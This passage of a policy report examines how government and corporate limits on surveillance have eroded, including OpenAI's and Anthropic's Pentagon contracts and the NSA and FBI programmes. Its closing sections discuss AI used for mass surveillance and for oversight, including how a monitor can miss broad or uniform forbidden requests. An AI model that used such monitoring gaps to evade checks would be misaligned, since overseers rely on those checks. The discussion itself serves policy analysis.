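| What the company can do about a breach | Nothing technical | Block a use with its software, or end the contract |

OpenAI has a good case on enforcement. Anthropic's limit was stricter on paper, but the company relied on the Pentagon's word that it was complying. OpenAI says its software monitors how people use the system. That is closer to a promise built into the design, and the earlier cases suggest that such promises hold up better than policies. But only OpenAI and the Pentagon know how well the software works, and OpenAI's cleared staff could not describe a secret programme in public, just as Senator Wyden could not in 2011.

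The September ruling may also make this kind of safeguard riskier to have. Under Katsas's reading of the statute, the test is whether a company might interfere with how its product works, regardless of the reason. OpenAI has kept more power than Anthropic ever had to interfere with a model already in use, since it can change its filters at any time. The Pentagon agreed to that arrangement, so it has no complaint now, but in a dispute over a blocked request, the same argument could be used against OpenAI. The company says it could end the contract if the government broke its terms, but Henderson's warning applies to that choice too.

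### What "lawful" leaves open

A clause that permits any lawful use is only as strict as the law, and the executive branch usually decides what the law means before any judge rules on it. A contract signed during the NSA's bulk collection of phone records could have limited the agency to lawful surveillance, and the programme would still have continued under the government's secret interpretation of "relevant".

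The president or the Pentagon can change several of the rules that OpenAI's contract cites, including Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's own directives. OpenAI says a later change would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published clauses support this for autonomous weapons, where they cite a directive by its date, 25 January 2023. But they give no date for the surveillance laws, and they require the Pentagon to comply with "applicable" law, which most readers would take to mean the law in force when the Pentagon acts. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the point.

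The largest gap in the law concerns data that the government buys. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location history. Phone apps often collect similar data, which brokers sell. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling does not apply when an agency buys data that anyone can buy, because the agency is not forcing anyone to hand it over.

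The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Wyden in January 2021 that it bought location data from phone apps and did not think it needed a warrant. The agency kept data from phones inside the United States separately, and said its staff had received permission to search that data five times in two and a half years. The small number is a sign of some care, but the limit was an internal rule. A report by advisers to the director of national intelligence, declassified in June 2023, found that purchased data can be as sensitive as information that agencies could once get only by targeting someone.

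In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never took up the bill. Agencies still consider such purchases lawful, and a contract for "any lawful use" lets them use an AI system to sort through the data. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* suggests that this was the central issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A company that refuses to help with mass surveillance of Americans may well be refusing to do something legal.

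### What "intentionally" leaves open

OpenAI's added clause goes further than the law here because it explicitly forbids the department to deliberately track Americans with purchased data. Three days of public criticism led to this improvement. It remains uncertain how much tracking the department could do without calling it deliberate.

Suppose an analyst has bought the locations of two million phones around an American port, and asks the system which of them have been near a foreign spy's phone. The system has to check every phone in the file to answer, and it might return 300 that belong to Americans who used the same café as the spy. The Pentagon could plausibly say that it deliberately tracked only the spy and came across the Americans by accident. If the analyst then asks where those 300 phones are at night, the tracking of the Americans is plainly deliberate, but by then the system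 has already picked them out.

The Pentagon could call the 300 "incidental", as officials do with Americans' messages under Section 702. OpenAI's clause makes this harder, since it covers the "use" of bought data as well as its purchase. But much still depends on who judges the intention. The contract records how the department "understands" the limit, and in a classified programme the department would also apply it.

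Other limits of the clause are easier to see. It protects "U.S. persons and nationals", and in surveillance law a US person is a citizen or permanent resident. Foreign students and asylum seekers living in the country are therefore not covered, nor were they under Anthropic's terms if "Americans" meant the same group. The contract is with the Pentagon, so it does not bind the FBI or Homeland Security, which would need their own agreements. The ban on use by the NSA seems to rest on an assurance, because OpenAI's published clauses do not contain it. The Intercept (2026) complained that the company's "muddled messaging" that week had raised more doubts than it settled.

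No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used either company's models for large-scale surveillance of Americans. If it did, the gaps in the contracts' wording would leave outsiders with little to judge its conduct against.

### Who should set the limit

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic: voters can remove a president but not the executives of an AI company. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Katsas as saying that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. There is also a practical argument that commanders need to know what a system will do before they depend on it, and that an army would have trouble planning if each supplier wrote its own rules. A company that can refuse to help with surveillance for good reasons can also refuse other requests for bad ones.

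Anthropic concedes a good part of this. In early March it wrote that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. A supplier that had to approve each mission would hold a veto, whereas one that states a general limit in advance is more like a builder who won't put up a certain kind of building, and the customer can go elsewhere. But Michael testified that in a meeting on 4 December the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that account is right, Anthropic itself blurred the distinction, and the Pentagon had reason to worry about having to call the company for permission.

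The democratic argument is weaker on surveillance than on weapons. In the United States, Congress is the elected body that sets limits on surveillance of citizens, and it has not decided whether the military may use AI to analyse data bought from brokers. An "any lawful use" clause lets the executive decide instead. Supporters of Anthropic's position say someone has to keep limits in place until Congress acts, because technology moves faster than legislation and outsiders cannot see what a secret programme does. Those who filed briefs for Anthropic included former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities.

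I find no good answer in this argument to the question of who checks the company. A supplier's limit lasts only as long as its executives want it to, and Google's lasted less than seven years. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon was respecting the limits the company had fought for. A statute that covered purchased data would bind every agency and vendor, and courts could enforce it. Anthropic's refusal did make the gap in the law widely known, which may be its most useful effect.

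### The "voluntary" tests of June 2026

In June 2026 the government also promised to limit its control over AI companies. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require companies to get a licence.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is in practice a licensing system.

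The disclaimer was accurate about the order, which created no licence. Export controls come from other, existing laws, as did the police's power to obtain TraceTogether data. A company deciding whether to volunteer its next model for testing now has to consider the powers that the order left out. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework works.

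## How limits gave way, and which ones held

In June 2026 the US government disclaimed any licensing of AI models but used export controls to much the same effect. Few of the earlier promises were openly broken either. The table lists ten of them, with the lag from the first known use beyond the promise to the rule or ruling that curbed it.

| Made | Promiser and form | First use beyond it | Made public | Corrective rule | Lag in years | What remained |
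|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | Congress, statute on telegrams | Autumn 1945 | 1975 | FISA, October 1978 | 33 | Most NSA collection abroad |
| 1940 | Congress and the president, census law and proclamation | August 1943 (names) | 2007 | Return of the secrecy rules, 1947 | About 4 | Tables of small areas |
| 1976 | Congress, statute on tax returns | August 2025 | By November 2025, in court | Court order, November 2025 | 0.3 | The IRS agreement with ICE |
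| 1978 | Congress, FISA | October 2001 | June 2013 (phone records) | USA FREEDOM Act, June 2015 | 13.7 | Section 702, bought data, Executive Order 12333 |
| 2000 | British home secretary, assurance about RIPA | Early 2008 or before | Unknown; the council told the family | Magistrates' approval, November 2012 | At least 4.7 | Other public bodies' power to approve themselves |
| 2012 | Facebook, FTC order | December 2012 | March 2018 | New FTC order, July 2019 | 6.6 | Freedom to decide how much to collect |
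| 2014 | WhatsApp, blog post | August 2016 | Same day, by WhatsApp | None in the US | Still running | The sharing of phone numbers |
| Unknown, by 2017 | FBI, court-approved search rules | March 2017 or before | May 2023 (largest group) | Act of April 2024 | At least 7.1 | Searches without a warrant |
| 2020 | Singapore minister, speech | Unknown, May 2020 at the earliest | January 2021 | Act of February 2021 | At most 0.8 | Police access in serious cases, until 2023 |
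| 2024 | EU lawmakers, preamble on further extensions | July 2026 | Same day | None | Still running | The scanning exception, until April 2028 |

The decimals look more exact than the judgements behind them. WhatsApp's founder never mentioned phone numbers, so some readers would remove that row. The FBI's lag falls to about four years if its own new 2021 rules count as the correction. The release of census names was legal at the time. The secrecy rules came back sixty years before any outsider could prove the release, so public anger played no part in that correction.

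Secrecy accounts for most of the longest delays in correction. The telegram programme ran for thirty years before the Senate exposed it, and Congress took three more years to pass FISA. The bulk collection of phone records stayed secret for almost twelve years and continued for two years after the leak. Facebook's breach came to light after more than five years and was punished sixteen months later. Once the public knew, correction took between one month, in Singapore, and three years.

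### Seven ways round a promise

Officials and companies usually got past a limit without contradicting its words. They did it in seven main ways.

- They redefined a word. The government persuaded the FISA court that everyone's phone records were "relevant" to terrorism, and the FBI decided that filtering messages by an American's name was not a "query".
- They relied on a secret legal reading, as when Justice Department lawyers advised in 2001 that the president could bypass FISA.
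- They added a new purpose, as the NSA did when it began looking for American protesters in its foreign intercepts.
- They left office, and their successors owed nothing. The Justice Department's 2024 letter about which companies it would compel lost its force this way.
- They used a second legal route, as Singapore's police did with the ordinary criminal code.
- They legalised a practice after its exposure, as Britain did with bulk phone data in 2016.
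- They renewed a temporary law, as the EU did with message scanning.

One programme can get past its limits in several of these ways. The collection of phone records began in 2001 under a secret reading of the law, and from 2006 it relied on a redefined word instead. After it ended, the NSA was still buying some records of Americans' internet traffic from commercial sellers.

Each way of getting around a promise needs its own fix, and the fixes have gaps. Congress passed a publication rule in 2015 to end secret interpretations of the law, but the Congressional Research Service notes that rulings are often published several months after they are issued. Better drafting would not have helped in Mainz or at the IRS, where the limits failed because someone was under pressure.

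### How a breach becomes routine

The engineers Diane Vaughan studied took each shuttle's safe return as a sign that the damaged seals were tolerable. FBI staff got a similar signal when nothing happened after their searches. Under the system's default settings, an agent checking a crime victim's name could break the rule with an ordinary keystroke, get an answer or none, and move to the next name. A new colleague learning the job would have seen nothing to question.

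In March 2017 the FBI ran a search of more than 70,000 identifiers against its lawyers' advice, much as NASA managers overruled engineers before Challenger's last launch. The search led to no comparable disaster, and the FBI's practices came to light because Justice Department reviewers and a judge examined the records.

The FBI's habit was also easier to break than Vaughan's account might suggest. The number of searches fell steeply within a year of the 2021 reforms. The bureau changed several rules at once, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. But the reforms changed the default setting on agents' screens, and thousands of agents probably did not change their minds about privacy within a year. Poor design of the search page may therefore explain much of what looked like culture.

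### Asking only whether it is lawful

Vaughan helps to explain why people break rules without noticing. The NSA's phone records programme raises another problem, because even if analysts had followed every rule on searches, the agency would still have held records of nearly everyone's calls.

Margo Schlanger, a law professor and former civil rights officer at the Department of Homeland Security, defines "intelligence legalism" as the combination of rules with the status of law, "some limited court enforcement of those rules", and power for lawyers (quoted in *Beyond Intelligence Legalism*, 2015). An agency with this habit asks whether a programme is lawful but tends not to ask whether it should exist.

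Schlanger's *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*, published by Just Security, traces the system of compliance and oversight to the 1970s, when reformers wanted to curb abuses by spies. It describes hundreds of people who now spend most of their working days on this work. She criticizes the job they have, not their diligence or good faith. The abstract of her main paper, reprinted by Schneier in *The NSA and "Intelligence Legalism"*, describes the NSA's oversight offices as almost entirely compliance offices, which help staff follow the existing rules and do not consider whether stricter rules would protect people better. She argues that even perfect compliance would be "too paltry a goal".

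In 2009 the FISA court and the NSA spent months bringing the agency's alert list for phone records into line with the court's orders. The public got no official judgement on whether the agency needed the records at all until President Obama's review group reported in December 2013.

In *Plots, murders, and money*, Cayford, Pieters and Hijzen (2018) searched about 150 public documents from American and British oversight bodies, most of them from 2006 to 2016, for judgements on whether surveillance worked. They found only two examples. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had taken up the question on its own initiative, and the other example began with a complaint to a Pentagon hotline about an NSA data system called TRAILBLAZER. An earlier study by the same researchers had found that intelligence officials rely on the law to decide whether surveillance is proportionate. The overseers,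 in turn, mostly checked whether surveillance was legal. Secret reviews may have gone further, and the 2018 study did not include David Anderson's 2016 review of Britain's bulk powers, which did examine results.

Some critics think Schlanger is too kind to the agencies. *The Surveillance State's Legalism Isn't About Morals, It's About Manipulating the Rules*, a reply to her on Just Security, argues that they bend the rules to fit what they already want to do. The secret meaning of "relevant" supports this, since hardly anyone would have arrived at it by reading the statute. A review of Schlanger's paper on Jotwell, a site where law professors review each other's work, describes the NSA as deeply committed to legal compliance and not a rogue enterprise. The agency's reports of its own errors to the court support that reading. Both descriptions can be true if lawyers at the top of the agency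 stretch the rules and its staff then carefully follow the stretched version.

Bigo, Mc Cluskey and Tréguer take a harsher view in *Intelligence Oversight in Times of Transnational Impunity*, arguing that weak oversight has helped make secret state violence look legitimate and that scandals have led to only marginal reforms. Britain's 2016 act supports their argument, because Parliament responded to the exposure of bulk collection by authorising it. The argument fits less well with the end of bulk collection of phone records in the United States, or with the NSA's 2017 decision to stop collecting messages that merely mentioned a target.

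Legalism deserves some defence too. In October 1967, one day after the army asked, the NSA began looking for foreign influence on American protesters. A lawyer with the power to stop the work until someone determined whether it was legal would have been a great improvement. Nobody can sue an agency for being unwise, but a judge can enforce a ruling on what is lawful, as Judge John Bates did in 2011.

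Schlanger wants to keep the agencies' lawyers and also place people who care about civil liberties throughout the agencies, with real influence, instead of confining them to what she calls "Offices of Goodness". Events since then suggest that even brave, well-placed insiders may not last if the president can dismiss them. The White House removed three of the oversight board's members in 2025, and the FBI reportedly moved to close the office it had created to prevent surveillance abuses.

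### Limits that held

The firmest limits in these cases were built into a system's design, as in Apple and Google's exposure notification. WhatsApp's message encryption outlasted its founders' independence and their refusal to carry advertisements.

Intruders took over existing access mechanisms at Vodafone Greece and Juniper. They cannot do the same with mandatory key escrow, which Congress never imposed on Americans, or with Apple's photo scanner, which the company never released.

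Protections built into a product still depend on whoever controls it. Apple has not agreed to build a back door for Britain, but it has stopped offering new users there its strongest encryption setting.

Courts enforced limits better when someone argued against the government. The FISA judges who kept approving the phone records programme heard only the government's side, and the first federal appeals court to hear both sides held that the law did not allow the programme. Ordinary courts and the FISA court have also disagreed over searches for Americans in Section 702 data. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, an ordinary appeals court gave support in 2019, in Agron Hasbajrami's case, to the argument that such searches need a warrant or a recognised exception. A trial judge later found a Fourth Amendment violation in that case. The FISA court has rejected the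 warrant argument.

Having an opposing side in court doesn't guarantee a different result, since one trial judge upheld the phone records programme after a full argument. People can challenge surveillance only if they know about it, as Jenny Paton did in Poole.

The remaining safeguard is disclosure by insiders such as Edward Snowden. In Democracy Journal's *Infiltrate the NSA*, Schlanger writes that the country had seen such an opening only once before, in the mid-1970s. Two in about forty years is too few to rely on. Insiders who protest without publishing have had mixed results. In 2004 senior officials forced changes to Bush's surveillance programme by threatening to resign together, though the public learned nothing. In 2025 the acting head of the IRS resigned alone, and the agency still sent ICE taxpayers' addresses four months later.

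### Two laws that expired in 2026

A sunset clause ends a power without anyone having to find a breach, win a case or leak a document. Two took effect in 2026, the EU's clause on message scanning after 3 April and the US clause on Section 702 on 12 June. It is hard to show that much surveillance stopped in either case.

The American lapse came after two short postponements. Congress moved the deadline from 20 to 30 April, then added 45 days, with the House voting 261 to 111, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Senate had declined to take up a three-year renewal that the House had passed the day before. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) noted that the expiry was the law's first lapse since Congress passed it in 2008. But collection continued under the transition rules, so as of 8 December it had not stopped and then resumed,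 in the same form or a changed one.

Congress wrote those transition rules on purpose. The Brennan Center pointed to them in the spring, when supporters of renewal warned that surveillance would "go dark". The rules make a sunset clause much less able to stop surveillance. They also remove the best argument for renewing quickly, which gives opponents nine months to press for a warrant requirement. Whether opponents use that time well depends partly on the defence bill.

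In the EU, by contrast, the legal permission to scan disappeared overnight and was not restored for 118 days. The day the law expired, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said in a joint statement, published by Microsoft as *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (2026), that they would "continue to take voluntary action" on their messaging services. Heise's *Chat control* reported a Commission spokesperson's view that companies without a legal basis could no longer look for abuse in private messages. On that view, the four companies had announced that they would keep doing something that had just become illegal.

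It is unclear how much scanning stopped. During an earlier gap that began in December 2020, Facebook switched off its scanning in Europe, and the IWF cites a 58% fall in reports of abuse over 18 weeks. No comparable figure has appeared for 2026. The new law requires companies to publish how much data they process and their error rates, with the first reports due around the end of January 2027. Those reports need only cover scanning under that law, so the gap itself may never be documented.

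The restored regulation was slightly narrower because it excluded encrypted messages. Breyer, in *EU governments adopt return of Chat Control 1.0*, calls this exemption symbolic. He also argues that most voting members had opposed the regulation, which was true of the text the governments sent. After Parliament added the encryption clause, it voted again, and 276 members wanted to reject the text while 286 did not, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). So the exemption seems to have won over enough members to change the result, whatever its technical effect.

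The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) omits the 2024 assurance about further extensions and limits the exception only to the time needed for a permanent law. Lawmakers had just broken that assurance and may have preferred not to repeat it.

### Companies and states, crises and ordinary years

Companies changed course faster than governments when customers were watching. Apple postponed its photo scanning after four weeks of criticism, and OpenAI strengthened its Pentagon contract within days of publishing it. Flock began blocking some searches about a month after reporters obtained its logs. None of these corrections needed a court or a legislature, but Apple's and Flock's rest on company policy alone and could be reversed just as quickly. When users could not see the breach, companies did no better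 than governments. Facebook's breach took more than six years and a regulator to correct.

The state's corrections came later than the companies' and were stronger. After FISA, an official who bypassed the court risked prison, at least on paper. After the USA FREEDOM Act, the NSA stopped collecting phone records in bulk. No company in these cases accepted a comparable limit without a regulator's order.

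Crises explain fewer of the breaches than one might expect. The attack on Pearl Harbor led the government to suspend census secrecy, and September 11 led it to bypass the FISA court. But the army asked for the telegrams because a war had ended and it was about to lose access to them. Poole's council wanted to check a school application. ICE wanted better addresses. Singapore collected its contact records because of the pandemic, but police used them in an ordinary murder case.

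Emergency powers at least tended to be temporary. The wartime census provision expired in 1947, Section 215 carried a sunset date, and Singapore shut its system down in 2023. The telegram collection and the councils' powers to follow people had no set end date.

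## Do corrections come too late? The arguments on each side

Courts, legislators or regulators curbed most of the breaches in these cases, after lags of 15 weeks to 33 years. Critics who think such corrections come too late make a four-step argument.

1. The agency works in secret, so years can pass before anyone who might object finds out.
2. By then the power has defenders. Officials have built budgets and careers on it, companies that helped want legal protection, and no politician wants to have switched it off just before an attack.
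3. Legislators settle on a compromise that makes part of the practice legal, as Britain's did with bulk phone data in 2016.
4. The people already harmed get little back. The court that stopped the IRS could not make ICE forget 47,289 addresses.

The third step can happen even when an emergency ends on time. After the Paris attacks of 2015, France declared a state of emergency that let police search homes without a warrant. The Nation's *Even as ISIL Fades, States of Emergency Are Becoming Permanent* reported in 2017 that the government had renewed it six times and that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to make its measures permanent. The emergency ended that November, when a new counterterrorism law took effect that kept a version of the searches but required a judge's approval.

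A review can also widen a power. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974 at first covered only terrorism connected with Northern Ireland. In 1983 Lord Jellicoe reviewed it for the government and saw "little sense" in special powers aimed at only one kind of terrorist. Parliament extended the detention powers to international terrorism the next year. Global Campus of Human Rights, a network of universities, argues that parliamentary oversight improved the appeal procedures but embedded the powers and hid how exceptional they were.

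### Higgs's evidence

Robert Higgs set out the loose version of the ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). The Independent Institute, where Higgs is a senior fellow, summarises it as the claim that national crises eroded the traditional barriers to government's growth. Higgs thinks this happens partly through law, because wartime statutes and rulings stay on the books. New York's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Crises also change beliefs, and many Americans who opposed big government in 1930 had changed their minds after fifteen years of depression and war.

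Higgs's essay for Econlib includes figures for government spending as a percentage of national output.

| | 1913 | 1920 | 1937 | 1960 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 12.7 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| United States | 7.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 32.4 |
| Sweden | 10.4 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 64.1 |

Government spending as a share of GDP doubled in Britain between 1913 and 1920 and never fell back, while in neutral Sweden it hardly moved, as Higgs would predict. But Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, was spending almost twice the American share by 1996. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), concluded that most forms of government growth would probably have happened without war. Higgs accepts that long-term trends matter too, and argues that each crisis changes the trend that follows it.

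Sweden is strong evidence that crises are not the main cause of big government. It is much weaker evidence about surveillance, because a welfare state can grow through open votes on taxes and pensions, while the NSA's phone records programme grew without such votes.

### Volokh's cameras

The ratchet may have the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule say it lacks. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American law professor Volokh (2003) described several ways one decision can make a later one more likely, including one that involves street cameras.

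Suppose a city can choose between two plans. Under the modest plan, lamppost cameras record the street, and police erase the recordings after 24 hours. Under the broad plan, police keep the recordings and use face recognition. If cameras were free, 20% of voters would want none, 20% would want only the modest plan, and 60% would want the broad plan but accept the modest one. But 30% of the last two groups think cameras cost too much. A change needs 55% of the vote.

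1. The city votes on the broad plan. It gets 70% of the 60%, which is 42%, and fails.
2. The city votes on the modest plan. It gets 70% of the 80% who like it in principle, which is 56%, and passes. The city buys the cameras.
3. A few years later the city votes on the broad plan again. The cameras are already up, so nobody objects to the cost. It gets 60% and passes.

The same figures imply that the city would then keep the cameras. Taking them down would not recover the money, so only the 40% who dislike the broad plan would have a reason to vote for removal. The voters who wanted only the modest plan end up with the broad one, even though nobody in the example panicked, lied or changed their mind about privacy.

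Volokh invented the numbers, and the result depends on them. If everyone who opposed the broad plan at the start still opposed it once the cameras were up, the plan would fail again. But the example supplies the kind of mechanism Posner and Vermeule asked for, and that mechanism does not depend on an emergency. It fits Flock's network well, because a town that had paid for ten cameras could join a national search system at little extra cost.

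Volokh also points out that voters who want the modest plan may reject it only because they expect the broad one to follow, and then the city loses something useful. A constitutional rule against the broad plan would let them vote for the modest one without that fear. On this reasoning, firm limits can make it easier for a government to get new powers.

### Do emergency powers recede?

Besides pointing to the missing mechanism, Posner and Vermeule argue that if emergency powers always became permanent, sensible voters and legislators would expect this and grant fewer of them, so the ratchet theory "makes implausible assumptions about the rationality of individuals". Congress did show some of this foresight in 2001, when it put expiry dates on several Patriot Act powers. Posner and Vermeule also accuse believers in the ratchet of ignoring trends in the other direction, such as the growth of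 individual rights. Americans' protection against wiretapping was much stronger in 1980 than in 1940, despite three wars.

Posner and Vermeule also doubt that a ratchet would be bad. If a threat has grown permanently, they argue, powers should not return to their old level. *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004) adds that emergencies can free a country from a political system that has become stuck. They suggest that public support for security laws after an attack may reflect "a simple recalculation of costs" rather than panic. Their later book *Terror in the Balance* went further. A hostile review in The American Conservative attributes to it the view that checks and balances return in full once an emergency is over.

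Past repeals give some support to the view that governments can withdraw security powers. Vortex's *The Cliquet Effect and Antiterrorism Legislation* (2025), a university blog post, gives three examples. Spain dismantled Francisco Franco's anti-terrorism laws after his death, South Africa repealed its Internal Security Act in 1991, and Italy gradually withdrew the measures it had taken against political violence in the 1970s. But Spain and South Africa had to change their whole system of government first, and only Italy is much like the democracies discussed in this report.

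### Goldsmith's case for the checks

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, ran the Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004, after it had secretly advised that Bush could bypass the FISA court. In *Power and Constraint*, Goldsmith (2012) argued that the presidency after September 11 was both more powerful and more accountable than ever, because its new powers had met "thousands of barely visible legal and political constraints". Harvard Law School's *A Harmonious System of Mutual Frustration* gives examples from the book: journalists exposed the warrantless wiretapping, human rights lawyers won Supreme Court cases for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, and inspectors general investigated their own departments. By Goldsmith's account, Obama kept most of Bush's counterterrorism policies because Congress and the courts had already changed them.

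One objection to this is that the pushback had, in Goldsmith's words, "essentially blessed" the policies, which made them harder for Obama to drop. This comes close to the critics' third step. Another is that when the book appeared, the NSA had been collecting nearly everyone's phone records for over ten years without the public knowing. Judges had enforced some rules on the programme, but the constraints that Goldsmith praised had not stopped it. In *An Insufficiently Accountable Presidency*, the lawyer Baher Azmy, whose organisation had represented Guantánamo prisoners, calls the book insightful but disputes how much the groups Goldsmith praised could achieve.

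Goldsmith has since become more worried. In May 2025 he argued that much of President Trump's most aggressive conduct grew out of milder acts by earlier presidents, and that a constitutional amendment might be necessary, according to the notes in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Executive Functions Chat*. That December, in Executive Functions' *Trump's Impact on Executive Power, Eleven Months In*, Goldsmith and Bob Bauer, who had been Obama's White House counsel, called Trump's record mixed. They found that he had won unprecedented control inside the executive branch, where 212,840 civil servants had been fired or left, but that dozens of court orders still blocked parts of his programme. In March 2026, after the American attack on Iran, Goldsmith said the president's power to start a war lacked "any effective legal constraint", according to Executive Functions' *In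 the Media*.

The split between internal and external checks matters more for surveillance than for most subjects because people usually don't know when an agency reads their messages. The people inside the agency are the ones who could notice. By contrast, a university that loses its funding knows at once and can sue.

### The cost of acting early

Defenders of late correction also argue that governments must sometimes act before they know the facts. In October 2001, nobody knew whether more attacks were coming. A government that waits until it is sure a power is proportionate will sometimes wait too long, and people may die. If it acts sooner, some later correction is normal. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies but thinks the question is whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. By that test, growth in executive power does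 not prove failure.

This is a good defence of the first months but a much weaker one of the years that followed, because a government can use that time to find out whether the power works. The phone records programme ran for twelve years before an official review publicly concluded that it was not essential. Early limits also do not always lead to more deaths. Apple and Google built strict limits into their contact-tracing system from the start, and the app that used it in England and Wales still prevented a large number of infections, if the published estimates are roughly right. The harm was clearer in the EU's earlier gap in message scanning, when reports of child abuse fell by more than half.

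### What the cases support

Counting how many powers have lapsed or been repealed would settle part of this dispute, but few researchers have done so. Most case studies conclude that counterterrorism laws lead to repression, but Shor (2017) points out that they seldom compare a state's conduct before and after a law or look across many countries. The main international dataset lists almost 2,000 counterterrorism laws passed since the Second World War. It records when states added laws but not how many remain in force, so it cannot show whether powers recede. Partial counts favour the pessimists. Securing Europe, a Dutch university research project, found during Trump's first term that more than thirty American national emergencies were still in effect, including the one Bush declared on 14 September 2001.

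In the surveillance cases themselves, most powers shrank in one respect and survived or grew in another.

| Power | What shrank | What stayed or grew |
|---|---|---|
| NSA phone records | Bulk collection (2015), then the legal power (2020) | Purchases of internet records |
| Section 702 | Messages that only mention a target (2017), FBI searches for Americans (from 2021) | Targets, up by half between 2021 and 2025 |
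| British bulk phone data | Ministers' freedom to act without a judge | The collection |
| American encryption controls | Export limits (2000) | The wiretap law, extended to broadband in 2005 |
| EU message scanning | Encrypted messages (2026) | All other voluntary scanning |
| Singapore's contact records | The whole system (2023) | The records from one murder case |

Two of the clearest retreats came after the powers had lost their value. The NSA gave up phone records after people had changed how they communicated, and Singapore closed its system as the pandemic faded. Posner and Vermeule would say that powers follow needs, as they should, while a pessimist would say that agencies give up only what they no longer want. Both descriptions fit these cases. The better evidence against the pessimists is that the NSA, under pressure from the FISA court, stopped collecting messages that merely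 mentioned a target, though it wanted them, and that companies defeated the export limits.

The growth in Section 702 targets fits Posner and Vermeule's view that long-term change, more than crisis, drives these powers. But this is not reassuring, because steady growth is as hard to reverse as sudden growth and attracts less attention.

The skewed choice of cases makes failure look too common and also affects the lags. Undiscovered breaches have no lag yet, so the measured lags are probably shorter than the true average. The cases may also leave out attacks that secret surveillance prevented. Every case comes from a country where a court, a parliament or a reporter could act on a breach.

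### What AI could change

In the past, a government that collected everything still had to find people to read it. Suppose each of 340 million Americans sends 40 messages a day of 15 words each. A reader who spends five seconds on a message can cover 144 people in an eight-hour day, so the government would need about 2.4 million readers. A language model that costs ten cents per 750,000 words (about a million tokens) could read the same messages for about $27,000 a day. The message counts are invented, but companies charged about that price for small models in 2025. Collecting the messages would cost more, and end-to-end encryption would prevent the government from reading many of them.

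Those readers could also refuse to take part or alert the public. Fisher (2025), a programmer, calls such people "implicit guardrails" in *Liberty by Design* and argues that institutions avoid some illegal acts because of this risk. Fisher argues that a fully automated institution would lose this restraint, and that once a government no longer depends on its staff, its leaders could abuse their power more easily and citizens would find it harder to resist. A correction that now takes years might then never come. Fisher concludes that democracies must change their institutions before strong AI arrives.

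Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, made a similar argument in March 2026 in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. Barak notes that one percent of East Germany's population served as informants for the secret police. AI could give a ruler a bureaucracy that never leaks or disobeys. Training each model to behave well might not be enough, because if a tax agency's leaders picked their political enemies for audit, a model handling one file might have no way to know, while a human auditor could learn of it from the news.

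This is a forecast, and none of the breaches in these cases happened at an automated agency. Human staff were also a weaker check than the argument implies. Hundreds of people must have handled the telegrams between 1945 and 1975, and none of them went public. But the exceptions mattered. Snowden's leak led to the end of bulk collection, and IRS staff refused ICE three times before one of them agreed.

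Developers could restore part of the check by training models to refuse. But in September 2026, an appeals court treated the refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude as a reason to uphold the Pentagon's label, so suppliers now have a reason to leave such refusals out.

### Can AI speed up correction too?

Barak also gives the main reply, that AI can scale up oversight as well as surveillance. For example, the IRS checked ICE's requests by looking for five digits in the address field, because nobody was going to read more than a million entries. A language model could have read them all and quickly flagged "Unknown Address". It could also have read the reasons FBI staff gave for their searches and flagged the ones that made no sense.

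Barak argues that this kind of monitoring doesn't have to be perfect, because mass surveillance happens on a large scale. If a monitor detects only one forbidden request in a hundred, an agency that makes 1,000 of them has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of going undetected. This assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of detecting each request. If the requests all look alike, a monitor that misses one may miss them all. An analyst can also search two million phones with a single request, which gives the monitor only one chance to detect it.

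The larger difficulty is that intelligence agencies can get AI sooner than the institutions that oversee them. An agency can buy it this year, while a court or a committee of Congress needs a budget, access to the agency's records and often a new law. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, describes police in Britain and Australia using live face recognition at protests, with courts reviewing it months later. Barak thinks researchers could learn to measure and prevent AI-enabled surveillance, but ends, "I am less confident that time will be sufficient."

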